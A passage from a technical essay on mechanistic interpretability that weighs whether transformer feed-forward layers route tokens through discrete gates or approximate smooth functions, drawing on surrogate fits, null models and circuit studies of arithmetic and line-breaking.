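2. A neuron's pre-activation z_i and an input entry x_j are jointly normal. One can therefore split x_j into a multiple of z_i and a part independent of z_i. The independent part adds nothing to the covariance, so Cov(σ(z_i), x_j) = Cov(z_i, x_j) · E[σ′(z_i)].
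3. The covariance of all the pre-activations with the inputs is W_in · C_xx. Putting the average slopes E[σ′(z_i)] on the diagonal of a matrix S gives C_yx = W_out · S · W_in · C_xx.
4. Multiplying by C_xx⁻¹ leaves W = W_out · S · W_in.

This is the formula for a layer with fixed gates, W_out · D · W_in, with each gate replaced by the neuron's average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on, so a neuron that is on 16% of the time contributes to the linear surrogate at 16% of its full strength.

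The quadratic fit follows the same plan but adds every product of two inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that makes about 308,000 features, and their covariance matrix would have about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg couldn't solve for the fit exactly, so they started with the solution for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and refined it by gradient descent.

A quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the output of a digit classifier with one hidden ReLU layer, measured on synthetic samples with the same means and covariances as the real digit classes. The linear fit grew much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps while the quadratic fit hardly changed, which suggests the network was learning mostly quadratic features in that period.

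The approximations also captured what the classifier relied on. Removing the ten of the 784 input directions that the linear fit used reduced the classifier to near-random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

A quadratic can closely fit a sharp gate when the inputs are bell-shaped, so the 95% does not show that the network has no real switches. A single ReLU neuron is a perfect gate, yet when its pre-activation is normally distributed around zero, the best linear fit explains 73% of the variance in its output and the best quadratic explains 97% (calculated). A low quadratic R² would not establish gating either, because a quadratic can also fit a smooth function poorly.

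Belrose and Rigg also leave language models to future work, so their method hasn't settled the question there. The assumption of Gaussian inputs may matter more for those models. Boix-Adsera found that mixture-of-experts replacements lost most of their advantage on Gaussian inputs, so an approximation calculated from such inputs could miss the structure that a routing account depends on.

### A probe with sixteen products

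Whipp tested real language-model layers for quadratic structure. He started from each layer's linear surrogate, froze it, and trained a small addition with 16 products:

Σ (a_r · x)(b_r · x) · c_r (summed over r = 1 to 16)

Here a_r, b_r and c_r are learned vectors. Across the 36 layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain in R² was below 0.01. The largest was 0.126, at layer 2 of Pythia. The gain was almost uncorrelated (0.004) with the variance the surrogate left unexplained. At layer 4 of llama-160m, for example, the surrogate missed 61% of the variance, and the 16 products recovered only 0.4 percentage points of it.

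Whipp concludes that the rest is "higher-order or distributed structure". Distributed structure is the simpler explanation. Each MLP in llama-160m has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. If a layer's nonlinear part consisted only of 3,072 unrelated, equally important products, a probe with 16 of them would recover about 0.5% of it. At layer 4 the probe recovered about 0.7%. The layer could therefore be purely quadratic and still give this result. Whipp accepts that a probe with more products might recover more.

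His control experiment is more informative. He replaced some layers with a small GELU network of 768 hidden neurons, a quarter as many as in GPT-2 Small's MLP. This network has the same kind of gates as that MLP, but it did little better than a linear map. R² rose from 0.74 to 0.77 at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, and from 0.40 to 0.48 at layer 1 of llama-160m. Adding products to the small network changed R² by at most 0.002.

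Small polynomials and small networks of gates both miss most of the residual, so these failures reflect how complicated the layers are and give no reason to prefer either account. Whipp suggests raising the polynomial's degree next, to distinguish products of many inputs from computation that isn't polynomial. The results could mislead, because a smooth function can also need a very high degree, as in the cosine example.

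### How fast the error should fall

A better test of the smooth account would check one of its predictions. Queiruga (2026) derives one in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*. If a layer approximates a smooth function piece by piece, its error should shrink at a known rate as the layer gets wider, and that rate should differ between ordinary and gated layers.

An ordinary layer with one input between 0 and 1 and n ReLU neurons with evenly spaced thresholds splits the input range into n pieces of width h = 1/n. Its output is a straight line on each piece. If the line meets the target curve f at both ends of a piece, the gap between them at a distance x into the piece is about f″ · x(h − x)/2, where f″ is the rate at which the slope of f changes. The root-mean-square size of this gap is f″ · h²/√120, so doubling the number of neurons halves h and divides the error by four.

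In a gated layer with ReLU gates, each open neuron contributes a quadratic. This lets the layer match f″ in every piece, leaving an error of f‴ · h³/√472.5, so doubling the number of neurons divides the error by eight. On a log-log plot of error against number of neurons, the slope should be −2 for ordinary layers and −3 for gated ones.

Queiruga trained networks of up to 50 neurons on one synthetic function of a single input and measured slopes of −2.13 and −3.08. He then tried problems with more inputs, where he expected the slopes to shrink in proportion to the number of inputs.

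| Problem | Inputs | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| sin(4x) · sin(4y) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (synthetic) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Friedman 2 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| Friedman 3 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Aerofoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The one-input result matches the theory closely, and the gated layer has the steeper slope on every problem except house prices. But these are small regression problems, and the advantage could disappear in a language model. With 768 inputs, the same rule would give slopes of about −0.003 and −0.004, so by calculation, doubling the width would reduce the error by only 0.2% or 0.3%. The advantage could persist only if real tokens vary along a few directions at a time.

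Bilinear layers also pose a problem for this explanation of why gated layers succeed. They have no thresholds, so they can't divide the input range into pieces. With one input, a bilinear layer of any width computes a single parabola, so adding width almost immediately stops reducing its error. Yet in Shazeer's experiments, bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU.

The slopes could still help separate the two accounts. Ordinary and gated layers can each reproduce |x − 0.3| exactly with two neurons, so adding more would not help. If a real MLP made a few clean decisions, replacements of increasing width should improve quickly and then level off, with little difference between the two designs. If the MLP approximated a smooth function, the replacements should keep improving at a steady rate, with the gated ones improving faster. Queiruga hasn't tried this on a layer from a language model,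 and he warns that "real circuits may not be smooth enough to benefit".

### One variable and eight thresholds

The smooth account also has to explain the evidence for routing, above all the table in which N2123 fires more often as fewer consensus neurons fire. We can use a null model with no routing and as little other structure as possible to test how much structure is needed to explain this evidence. Any feature of the data that the null model reproduces can't be evidence for routing.

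If all eight neurons respond to one quantity u, such as how unusual a token's context is, we can rank all tokens by u from 0 to 100 and convert the firing rates in Balogh's data into thresholds. N2600 would fire below 57, N1831 below 69, N2361 below 72, N2 below 78, N2460 and N1245 below 79, and N2928 below 87. N2123 would fire above 88.7.

These eight neurons would be perfectly exclusive, because N2123 switches on only after the other seven have switched off. It would fire for 88% of the tokens at consensus level 0 and for none at any other level. But u varies continuously, and the layer's output could be any smooth function of u, including a linear one.

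Real neurons also respond to other things, so a realistic version needs noise. Let u be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let N2123 fire when u exceeds 1.21. Each consensus neuron fires when u plus its own random noise, with standard deviation 1.2, is below 1.03. The two cutoffs give the firing rates Balogh measured (11.3% for N2123 and an average of 74.5% for the other seven), and the noise level is the only other fitted number.

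| Consensus neurons firing | N2123 fires, measured | N2123 fires, null model (calculated) | Share of tokens, measured | Share of tokens, null model (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 94.7% | 94% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 of 7 | 83.6% | 80% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 7 | 56.5% | 55% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 of 7 | 24.4% | 29% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.3% | 11% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 4.5% | 3% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
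| 6 of 7 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 25.9% | 32.1% |

The match is close for such a simple model. Its average exclusivity is 95.9%, compared with 95.8% measured. When N2123 fires, about two of the seven consensus neurons fire with it, as in the real data. The model puts too many tokens at level 7, probably in part because its consensus neurons all share one threshold.

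N2123's drop of 94 percentage points from level 0 to level 7 therefore requires only eight neurons that follow the same quantity, not a division between tokens. Balogh had selected these eight because they follow the size of the residual. None of his 1,000 random sets of neurons came near a drop that large.

Even neurons chosen without such a search can vary with a shared quantity. Balogh reused the same neuron numbers in GPT-2 Large, where they in effect picked out eight arbitrary neurons. As the number of firing "consensus" neurons went from 0 to 3, N2123's firing rate still rose from 1.6% to 3.0%, 5.4% and 10.1%, and the output length rose from 41 to 47. The trend is as steady as in GPT-2 Small, but in the opposite direction.

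In the null model for GPT-2 Small, the average u is −0.9 at level 7, 0.6 at level 4 and 2.1 at level 0. The measured output length rises from 70 to 89 between levels 7 and 4, and from 89 to 194 between levels 4 and 0, so under this model length has to rise about six times as fast with u in the upper half of the range. This could mean a softened switch somewhere near u = 1, a gentle curve, or a long upper tail in u instead of a normal distribution. The firing rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because they depend on when neurons switch, not on how the output changes when they do.

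### Tests that could separate the accounts

Five tests would give different results under the two accounts. Researchers have run parts of most of them.

| Test | If the layer routes tokens | If it approximates a smooth function | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of pre-activations | Few tokens near the threshold, with a peak on either side | No gap at the threshold | Roughly, from published firing rates |
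| Path between two inputs | The slope changes in one short stretch | The slope changes all along the path | On whole models, not single MLPs |
| Routed and smooth surrogates of equal size | The routed one has the smaller error | The smooth one has the smaller error | Each separately |
| Exchanged gates | Large effect between groups, small effect within them | Effect grows gradually with the difference between tokens | In a layer with a built-in router |
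| Other seeds, sizes and texts | The same division returns | Thresholds move and bends get finer as layers widen | Texts in part, seeds and sizes not properly |

**Density.** If a neuron acts as a switch, few tokens should have pre-activations near its threshold. Balogh reports that N2123's output exceeds 0.01 for 13.1% of tokens, 0.1 for 11.3%, 0.5 for 7.9% and 1.0 for 6.2%. Converted back to pre-activations, these figures give a density of about 12% of tokens per unit for outputs between 0.01 and 0.1, 7% between 0.1 and 0.5, and 4% between 0.5 and 1.0 (calculated). Density is therefore highest in the range closest to the threshold, where a switch should have the fewest tokens.

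For the consensus neurons, the average rates at the same four levels are 79.2%, 74.5%, 50.9% and 23.4%. One bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7 matches them to within about five percentage points (calculated). These figures favor the smooth account, but they pool seven neurons, include nothing below the threshold, and do not rule out a second cluster of very high outputs in N2123. A histogram of each neuron's pre-activations would settle this.

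One test moves in small steps from one token's input vector to another's and records the MLP's output at each step. A useful score is the share of the total change in slope that falls within the tenth of the path where the slope changes most. This share is 100% for |x| on a path that crosses zero and 10% for x². Points along the path may not resemble any real token's input, so the same measurement is needed as a control on pairs of tokens from within one supposed group.

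*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) found regions in the residual stream of whole transformers within which outputs are very similar. These regions seem to be much larger than those in which every gate stays fixed. That is encouraging for routing, which requires many small regions to behave alike. But a whole model can produce plateaus in its output without a branching MLP, because the final conversion of scores to probabilities flattens both extremes. With two candidate words, if the second's score minus the first's rises steadily from −10 to 10, the second's probability stays below 10% for the first 39% of the path and above 90% for the last 39% (calculated).

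Two approximations of a GPT-2 Small feed-forward layer could be compared at equal size. One would use a router to pick one of four affine maps, and the other would combine a single affine map with 770 learned products. Each would have about 2.37 million parameters. Training both on the same tokens and comparing their errors on new ones would test whether switching between a few affine maps approximates the layer better than a smooth function does. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would check that the result doesn't depend on having chosen four maps.

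So far each side has competed alone. Balogh's external gates had no smooth rival. Whipp's products had no routed rival.

**Exchanged gates.** This is the only one of the five that changes the supposed decision while keeping the signal fixed. For tokens a and b, one computes

W_out · D(x_b) · (W_in · x_a + b_in) + b_out

which processes a's signal with b's gates. Three small layers show what to expect:

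- **A branch.** In the layer that computes |x|, take a signal of 3. Gates from any other positive input leave the output at 3, while gates from any negative input change it to −3.
- **The identity.** In the layer that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the output is 3 with either set of gates. The exchange therefore separates this layer from the branch.
- **A curve.** In the eight-neuron approximation of x², a signal of 0.9 gives 0.825. With gates from 0.6 it gives 0.75, with gates from 0.3 it gives 0.55, and with gates from 0.1 it gives 0.225. The effect grows step by step as the inputs move apart.

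Schug exchanged gating weights between prompts, but in a layer with a separate gating network. The closest evidence for ordinary models comes from Golden's frozen matrices. They are nearly exact only for the input on which he computed them, so exchanging gates must have some effect, as both gating and smooth approximation predict. To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment could measure whether the error jumps when the tokens whose gates are exchanged come from different consensus levels, or grows steadily with the distance between them.

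Whipp repeated his linear R² measurements on other kinds of text, but nobody has done the same for the consensus pattern. Whipp's three random seeds vary only the training of the replacement layers. Testing whether the results hold across seeds would require training the language model itself several times.

Any eight neurons selected for following one quantity could produce the consensus table, so finding it again in other models wouldn't be enough to show gating. A replication should repeat the neuron search in each model and then run the density, path or exchange test on the neurons it finds. Varying the layer's width would be especially useful. Under the smooth account, a wider layer should spread the same bending over more and smaller changes of slope, whereas a real branch should stay in one place.

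## Layers whose function is known

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out what a network computes in enough detail to check both accounts against a known answer. These networks range from one-layer toy models to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so on a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 gives 11. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU neurons until the models added every pair of numbers correctly. They fixed the attention so that it only averages the vectors of the two numbers, which leaves all the nonlinear computation to the feed-forward layer.

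The trained network represents each number as an arrow from the center of a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, it does this at four frequencies, so that counting through all 59 numbers takes the arrow around the circle 12, 18, 21 or 22 times. If k is the angle per step at one frequency, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Averaging the arrows for a and b gives an arrow with angle θ = k(a + b)/2 and length r = |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. (For some pairs it points the opposite way, but this doesn't change the result.)
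2. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ, and its pre-activation is r · cos(θ − φ). It is on when the arrow lies within a quarter turn of φ.
3. For each possible answer c, the neuron adds its output times cos(kc − 2φ). The angle in its output weights is twice its preferred angle.
4. The preferred angles lie all around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) · cos(kc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

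The result, multiplied by r, is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the total. In effect, the layer takes a vector and returns one of the same length at twice the angle.

About half of the neurons at each frequency are on for any input, and a single neuron's state indicates only which half of the circle the arrow is in. As the arrow turns, neurons switch off at one edge of the active half and others switch on at the opposite edge. Their pre-activations are near zero, so this switching barely changes the output. Pre-activations near this threshold are also the most common (calculated), whereas a switch should have few inputs there.

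Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. The z/2 parts cancel around the circle, so the output comes entirely from the |z|/2 parts. Earlier sections used |z| as the clearest example of a branch, but here about a hundred copies with bends in different places add up to a smooth rotation. Turning the arrow by half a circle leaves the output unchanged, so the best linear map from the arrow to the output explains none of the variance (calculated). As with x², a linear R² of zero doesn't imply a decision.

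The evidence for this reading comes mostly from the weights. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, and the output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle. The sum differs from the true integral by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues also proved upper limits on the error, which range from 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap between these limits and the measured error to an incomplete understanding of how the network integrates.

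The spacing of the neurons' angles does not by itself explain the network's low error. With evenly spaced angles, the error would be up to 18% of the peak value for 8 neurons, 4% for 16 and 1% for 32 (calculated). The real angles are much less regular. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring angles average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is close to random placement. About 116 neurons with random angles and equal weights would have an error of around 25% (calculated), but the measured error is 5%. The network must compensate in some way, perhaps by giving isolated neurons larger weights.

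The result holds for many training runs, though not all. Of 151 models trained with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 models, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The calculation also involves more than the integral. The integral gives only a weak signal where r is close to zero, yet a formula without r fits the model's actual scores better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, which strengthens the correct answer where r is small. This correction is another approximate integral, so it is consistent with the smooth account.

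### Neurons that test conditions

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cooperation between neurons as majority voting. Each neuron gives a noisy signal about the sum, and the spread of angles cancels the noise. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that, with random angles, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

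In the preprint *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97. In most neurons, the input weights took roughly two values, one positive and one negative, which makes these neurons look much more like rules than neurons whose weights follow a smooth wave.

If the two values are exactly 1 and −1, a pair of numbers gives a pre-activation of 2, 0 or −2. The neuron then fires only if both numbers belong to its positive group, which is a clear condition of the form "if a and b are both in this set". But no single condition identifies the sum. Swaroop built networks by hand from such neurons, with random phases, and compared them with networks that use smooth waves and square each pre-activation:

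| Neurons | Accuracy, ReLU with two-valued input weights | Accuracy, squaring with smooth waves |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| 64 | 44.5% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 79.7% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

Networks that use squaring as their activation function need far fewer neurons for modular addition, even though squaring has no "off" state. The task therefore doesn't require switches, although a ReLU network can solve it with neurons that each test a condition. Someone who examined only those neurons one by one would probably describe the layer as a collection of rules and miss the smooth function that the neurons compute together.

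### Arithmetic by many small rules

The case for rules is stronger in ordinary arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

To find the components that matter for arithmetic, researchers replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the model use this information to raise the score of the correct answer.

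Nikankin and colleagues fixed all but about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these 16 layers at their average over arithmetic prompts. The model kept most of its performance on prompts it had answered correctly before the change. However, the fixed neurons could still supply anything that all arithmetic prompts have in common.

Many of the important neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one operand, for example when it is even, and often supply information to later layers instead of raising the answer's score directly.

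The rules combine by addition. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, another those of all answers from 120 to 160, and a third those of all answers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three increases. No single neuron determines the answer, and removing one may only reduce 158's lead over the other answers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

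The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required only about 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts covered by the rule, so the figure is less exact than it sounds. The researchers also defined the rule types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human bias may have influenced the categories.

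They tested the rules with two kinds of ablation:

- **By rule.** They zeroed all neurons of one type. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts.
- **By prompt.** They zeroed neurons whose rules covered a particular prompt, and compared this with zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't. The matching neurons mattered much more. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they tested.

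These results show that different neurons matter for different prompts, and that the rules help predict which ones. But the second comparison favors the matching neurons, because they are more likely to be active on the prompt and zeroing an inactive neuron changes little. A stricter control would match the two groups for activity as well as number.

The model's mistakes also look like the result of a weighted vote. Prompts the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total increase.

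Nikankin and colleagues' findings support a stronger form of neuron-level gating than the definition of ReLU guarantees, because the conditions that activate the neurons correspond to something in the task. They also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were specific to that operator, so the operator partly determines which neurons matter. They did not compare the layers with linear surrogates, so their work provides no evidence that the layers process some prompts nearly linearly and others not.

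Later research suggests that such rules may draw on a smooth representation of numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies have found that language models represent numbers with repeating waves, sometimes arranged in a helix. These studies include Kantamneni and Tegmark's "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (2025).

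A smooth wave can produce a sharp rule. The wave cos(2π(n − 8)/10) equals 1 for whole numbers that end in 8 and is at most 0.81 for all others. A neuron with this wave as input and a threshold of 0.9 would therefore activate for exactly the numbers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves of this kind play a part but argue that the full mechanism also uses many other features.

### Counting characters to break a line

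Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out how many more will fit, and predict a line break if the next word is too long. Its tokens don't include their lengths in characters, so the model must learn these too.

A feature is a direction that a separately trained dictionary uses to break each of the model's vectors into a few parts. Ten features track the number of characters in the line. For example, one is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active together.

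The averages of the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of its variance. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks like those of a spline.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Replacing its six-dimensional part with the average for another count could change whether the model predicted a line break. Erasing that part had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

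The discrete and continuous descriptions are both accurate, but the continuous one is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues say that listing separate features imposes a "complexity tax". Some of the discreteness may come from the dictionary, because its features have a built-in threshold. But the features aren't arbitrary, since dictionaries of three different sizes contained features with similar ranges.

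The last step is a real yes-or-no decision. The model represents the number of characters remaining, i, and the length of the next word, j, in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A single ReLU neuron could then compute

ReLU(j − i)

The neuron outputs 2 when 8 characters are left and the word needs 10, and zero when the word fits. On real text, the boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues also found features that are active only when the next word would exceed the line width.

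The model therefore measures a quantity smoothly and then applies a threshold to it. Attention does most of the measuring, affecting the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so the study leaves MLPs out of its explanation of how the count arises. It also doesn't trace the final threshold to particular MLP neurons. The study is good evidence that a language model can combine the two kinds of computation, but weaker evidence about how its feed-forward layers work.

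### A task with an explicit condition

Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, built a synthetic task that requires different operations, such as a sum or a maximum, depending on the input. They report that the network uses separate groups of neurons for these two operations. Their main evidence is a double dissociation, in which removing either group damages only the operation it serves. This is stronger evidence than a one-sided result, which could occur just because one operation is harder and breaks more easily.

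The paper's abstract gives no accuracies, model size or number of training runs, and it mentions no control that removed random neurons. Those neurons would need to match the real groups in number and activity. The dissociation is promising, but without these details it deserves less confidence than the results on modular addition and arithmetic.

Rahman and colleagues also claim that attention alone does not support input-dependent logic. This is too strong as a general claim, because attention weights already depend on the input. Suppose a prompt contains 3, 5 and an instruction. One attention head could weight the numbers equally and output twice their average, which is 8. A second could put nearly all its weight on the larger number and output 5. The instruction could turn off the unneeded head by directing that head's attention to a position that contributes zero.

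This shows only that a solution exists, and a particular attention-only model may still fail to learn it. A fair comparison would use models with the same number of parameters. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes attention-only language models with 48 layers, so such models need not be tiny.

The abstract also describes "generalist neurons" that route information to specialist ones. As with N2123, any such routing would have to run from one layer to a later one, because it can't happen within a single feed-forward layer.

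The task itself is nevertheless a good place to look for token-level routing. If the numbers enter as quantities, their sum is linear, but their maximum needs a bend:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The instruction can also act as a decision variable. If it subtracts 100 from a neuron's pre-activation for sums and nothing for maximums, the neuron stays off for every sum of small numbers. A layer of such neurons would be exactly linear for those sums and nonlinear for maximums. Researchers could test for this by measuring linear R² separately for each operation, then changing the instruction's contribution while keeping the numbers fixed.

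Rahman and colleagues report similar specialization in DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with different neurons for nouns and verbs. This result shows which words activate the neurons, but not that the layer processes nouns and verbs differently.

### How the task affects the structure

How a network uses its neurons seems to depend heavily on the structure of the task. When the output varies regularly with an angle or a count, the network can divide the computation among many neurons with staggered thresholds. For ordinary arithmetic on a limited range of numbers, many partial rules are useful because each one narrows down the answer. An explicit instruction makes it easy to open or close a whole group of neurons.

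The small mixture-of-experts models described earlier fit this pattern, because their routers sometimes separated the different digit operations involved in adding 7 but showed no such structure on modular addition.

These comparisons aren't controlled, because the models and methods differ along with the tasks. Yip and colleagues looked for a formula, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types of rules. Each approach makes a different kind of structure easier to find. A fairer test would be to train the same network on a smooth task and a task with distinct cases, then analyze both with the same methods.

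One layer can also contain both structures. In Swaroop's networks, the neurons test conditions while their sum approximates a smooth function of the same input. Different neurons in a layer of a large language model may also work in different ways. In a late Llama layer, 200 neurons are important for arithmetic, and the more than 13,000 others may follow smooth quantities, respond to instructions or do something else. Linear R² and similar scores give one number for the whole layer, so tests for gating would be more informative if researchers ran them separately for each task and group of neurons.

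## Where the comparison with program control flow holds and fails

Neurons can test conditions even when their layer as a whole computes something smooth. Balogh goes further and compares the last MLP of GPT-2 Small to a program that chooses between two courses of action. He makes five comparisons and qualifies each.

| Comparison | What it refers to in the layer | Balogh's qualification |
|---|---|---|
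| If/else | N2123 fires when the consensus neurons don't | He doesn't claim that the neurons are ideal binary gates |
| Exception handler | N2123 becomes active when the usual neurons disagree | N2123 shows which path is active but doesn't control it |
| Fast and slow path | Most tokens get nearly linear processing, the rest get more | All 3,072 neurons run on both paths |
| Quorum | A default applies while enough of the seven consensus neurons fire | No single neuron is a bottleneck |
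| Relay circuit | Each neuron passes or blocks a signal | The comparison is "an interpretive lens rather than a formal isomorphism" |

### Relays and quorums

In 1938, Claude Shannon showed that Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false, describes circuits of relays (electrically operated switches). Current flows through two switches in a row only if both conduct (AND), and through two switches side by side if at least one does (OR). This works because the strength of the current doesn't matter. In Balogh's example, 5 and 50 milliamps both count as "on".

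How strongly a neuron activates matters in an MLP, as Balogh accepts. A lamp behind two parallel relays is on whether one or both conduct, but two active neurons both add their outputs to the residual stream. We can work out what a relay circuit does from a list of its closed switches, but a list of active neurons doesn't determine the layer's output because it leaves out their strengths.

Balogh speculates that training may favor clean on/off signals because they survive interference better when 768 numbers have to carry many more than 768 features. The firing rates don't support this well. When a consensus neuron counts as firing, its gate is usually between 57% and 87% open.

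The consensus neurons have no quorum, in the sense of a fixed number of votes needed for a decision. N2123's firing rate drops below half between two and three active consensus neurons. The MLP stops raising the probability of the correct word between three and four in the March preprint, and between four and five in the April preprint. A gradual change would produce this disagreement, because the apparent threshold would depend on what one measures.

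### The published pseudocode

In April, Balogh condensed the layer into a short block of pseudocode, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Count how many of the seven consensus neurons fire.
2. Set "exception" to true if N2123 fires.
3. If "exception" is true, run the 20 exception neurons, which reset the vocabulary, suppress wrong candidates and detect boundaries.
4. Otherwise, the MLP's contribution does harm, but the architecture offers no way around it.
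5. In both cases, run the remaining 3,040 or so neurons.

His caption warns that this is "not a literal causal program". It has several gaps if read as one. No later step uses the count from step 1, and step 4 contains only comments. The neurons in step 3 also fire when the condition is false. N611, one of the Differentiators, fires for 67.2% of all tokens, but the condition holds for only 11.3%, so at least 83% of the neuron's firings occur when the condition is false (calculated). Some of those firings may be small negative outputs, which the April preprint also counts as firing.

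A program runs its steps in order, but a feed-forward layer adds all its neurons' outputs at once. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already predicts "moon" before the last MLP. Balogh adds the outputs of that layer's neuron groups one at a time. The Core group shifts the prediction toward "the", and the remaining neurons bring it back to "moon". The same pattern appeared in 10 of 12 prompts. But the model never produces these intermediate predictions, and adding the groups in another order could give a different sequence with the same final answer.

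### What a branch requires

Take the instruction "if x is above 5, return a, otherwise return b". It has four properties that make it a branch:

1. The condition is definitely true or definitely false.
2. Only one alternative runs.
3. The condition controls the choice, so changing it changes which alternative runs.
4. The result doesn't depend on the alternative that didn't run. If x is 7, changing b makes no difference.

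A program branches on a definite condition. We can always define one for the layer by choosing a cutoff, such as "at most two consensus neurons fire", but for the cutoff to matter, the layer's behavior should change noticeably there. The average output length never falls by more than 20% (calculated) between neighboring consensus levels, and no single step stands out.

The condition that N2123 would test is also unclear. Balogh writes that N2123 detects tokens where the model is still uncertain about what is happening. He tested this with 15 pairs of sentences such as "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", in which a reader may first take "the vet" as the object of "scratched". The other version replaces "scratched" with "struggled", which rules out that reading. GPT-2 generally gave the disambiguating word ("took" in this example) a lower probability in the "scratched" type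 of sentence, but N2123's average response was almost the same in both types (0.105 and 0.102). A test with 15 pairs would have detected only a fairly large difference.

A conditional in a program runs only one of its branches at a time. GPT-2 runs every MLP neuron for every token, so its MLP can meet this requirement only in the looser sense that one path's output has no effect. Balogh measured the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the MLP. It was 0.41 when no consensus neurons fired and 0.21 when all seven did. The MLP therefore still changes the prediction about half as much at full consensus, when it is supposed to be idle, as it does when no consensus neurons fire. In the April preprint, at full consensus, the MLP moved the correct word into first place for 7,674 tokens and out of it for 3,530.

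**Control.** N2123 fails this requirement because neither zeroing it nor forcing it on had a measurable effect. It resembles a log message, which records a condition without changing what the program does. The vector that enters the layer could still encode a condition across many of its 768 numbers, but Balogh hasn't tried changing one there.

**Independence from the other path.** The comparison holds better here. Zeroing the Core neurons raised perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus but lowered it by 0.4% at high consensus. In a true branch, zeroing them would have no effect at high consensus, so the neurons in the exception block matter mostly, though not only, where the pseudocode predicts. These figures would also fit a gradual increase in the neurons' influence as consensus falls.

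### Predicated execution

An MLP is closer to predicated execution than to branching. In predicated execution, the processor carries out the instructions for both alternatives and uses the condition as a mask to select which result to keep. For example, to find the absolute value of −3, it computes both −3 and 3, finds that the input is negative, and keeps 3. Graphics processors often work this way because they run the same instruction on many pieces of data at once and can't easily run different instructions for each piece.

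Predicated execution meets every requirement except the second. The condition is still definite and still controls the result, and the discarded value has no influence. Davis and Arel's 2013 experiment worked this way.

A single ReLU neuron also fits the description well, since it computes z and then keeps either z or zero. GELU fits less well, because its gate can pass part of a value, while a mask keeps all or none. If a processor applied a mask of 0.84 to the alternatives 3 and 8, it would return 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 8, or 3.8, which neither path produces.

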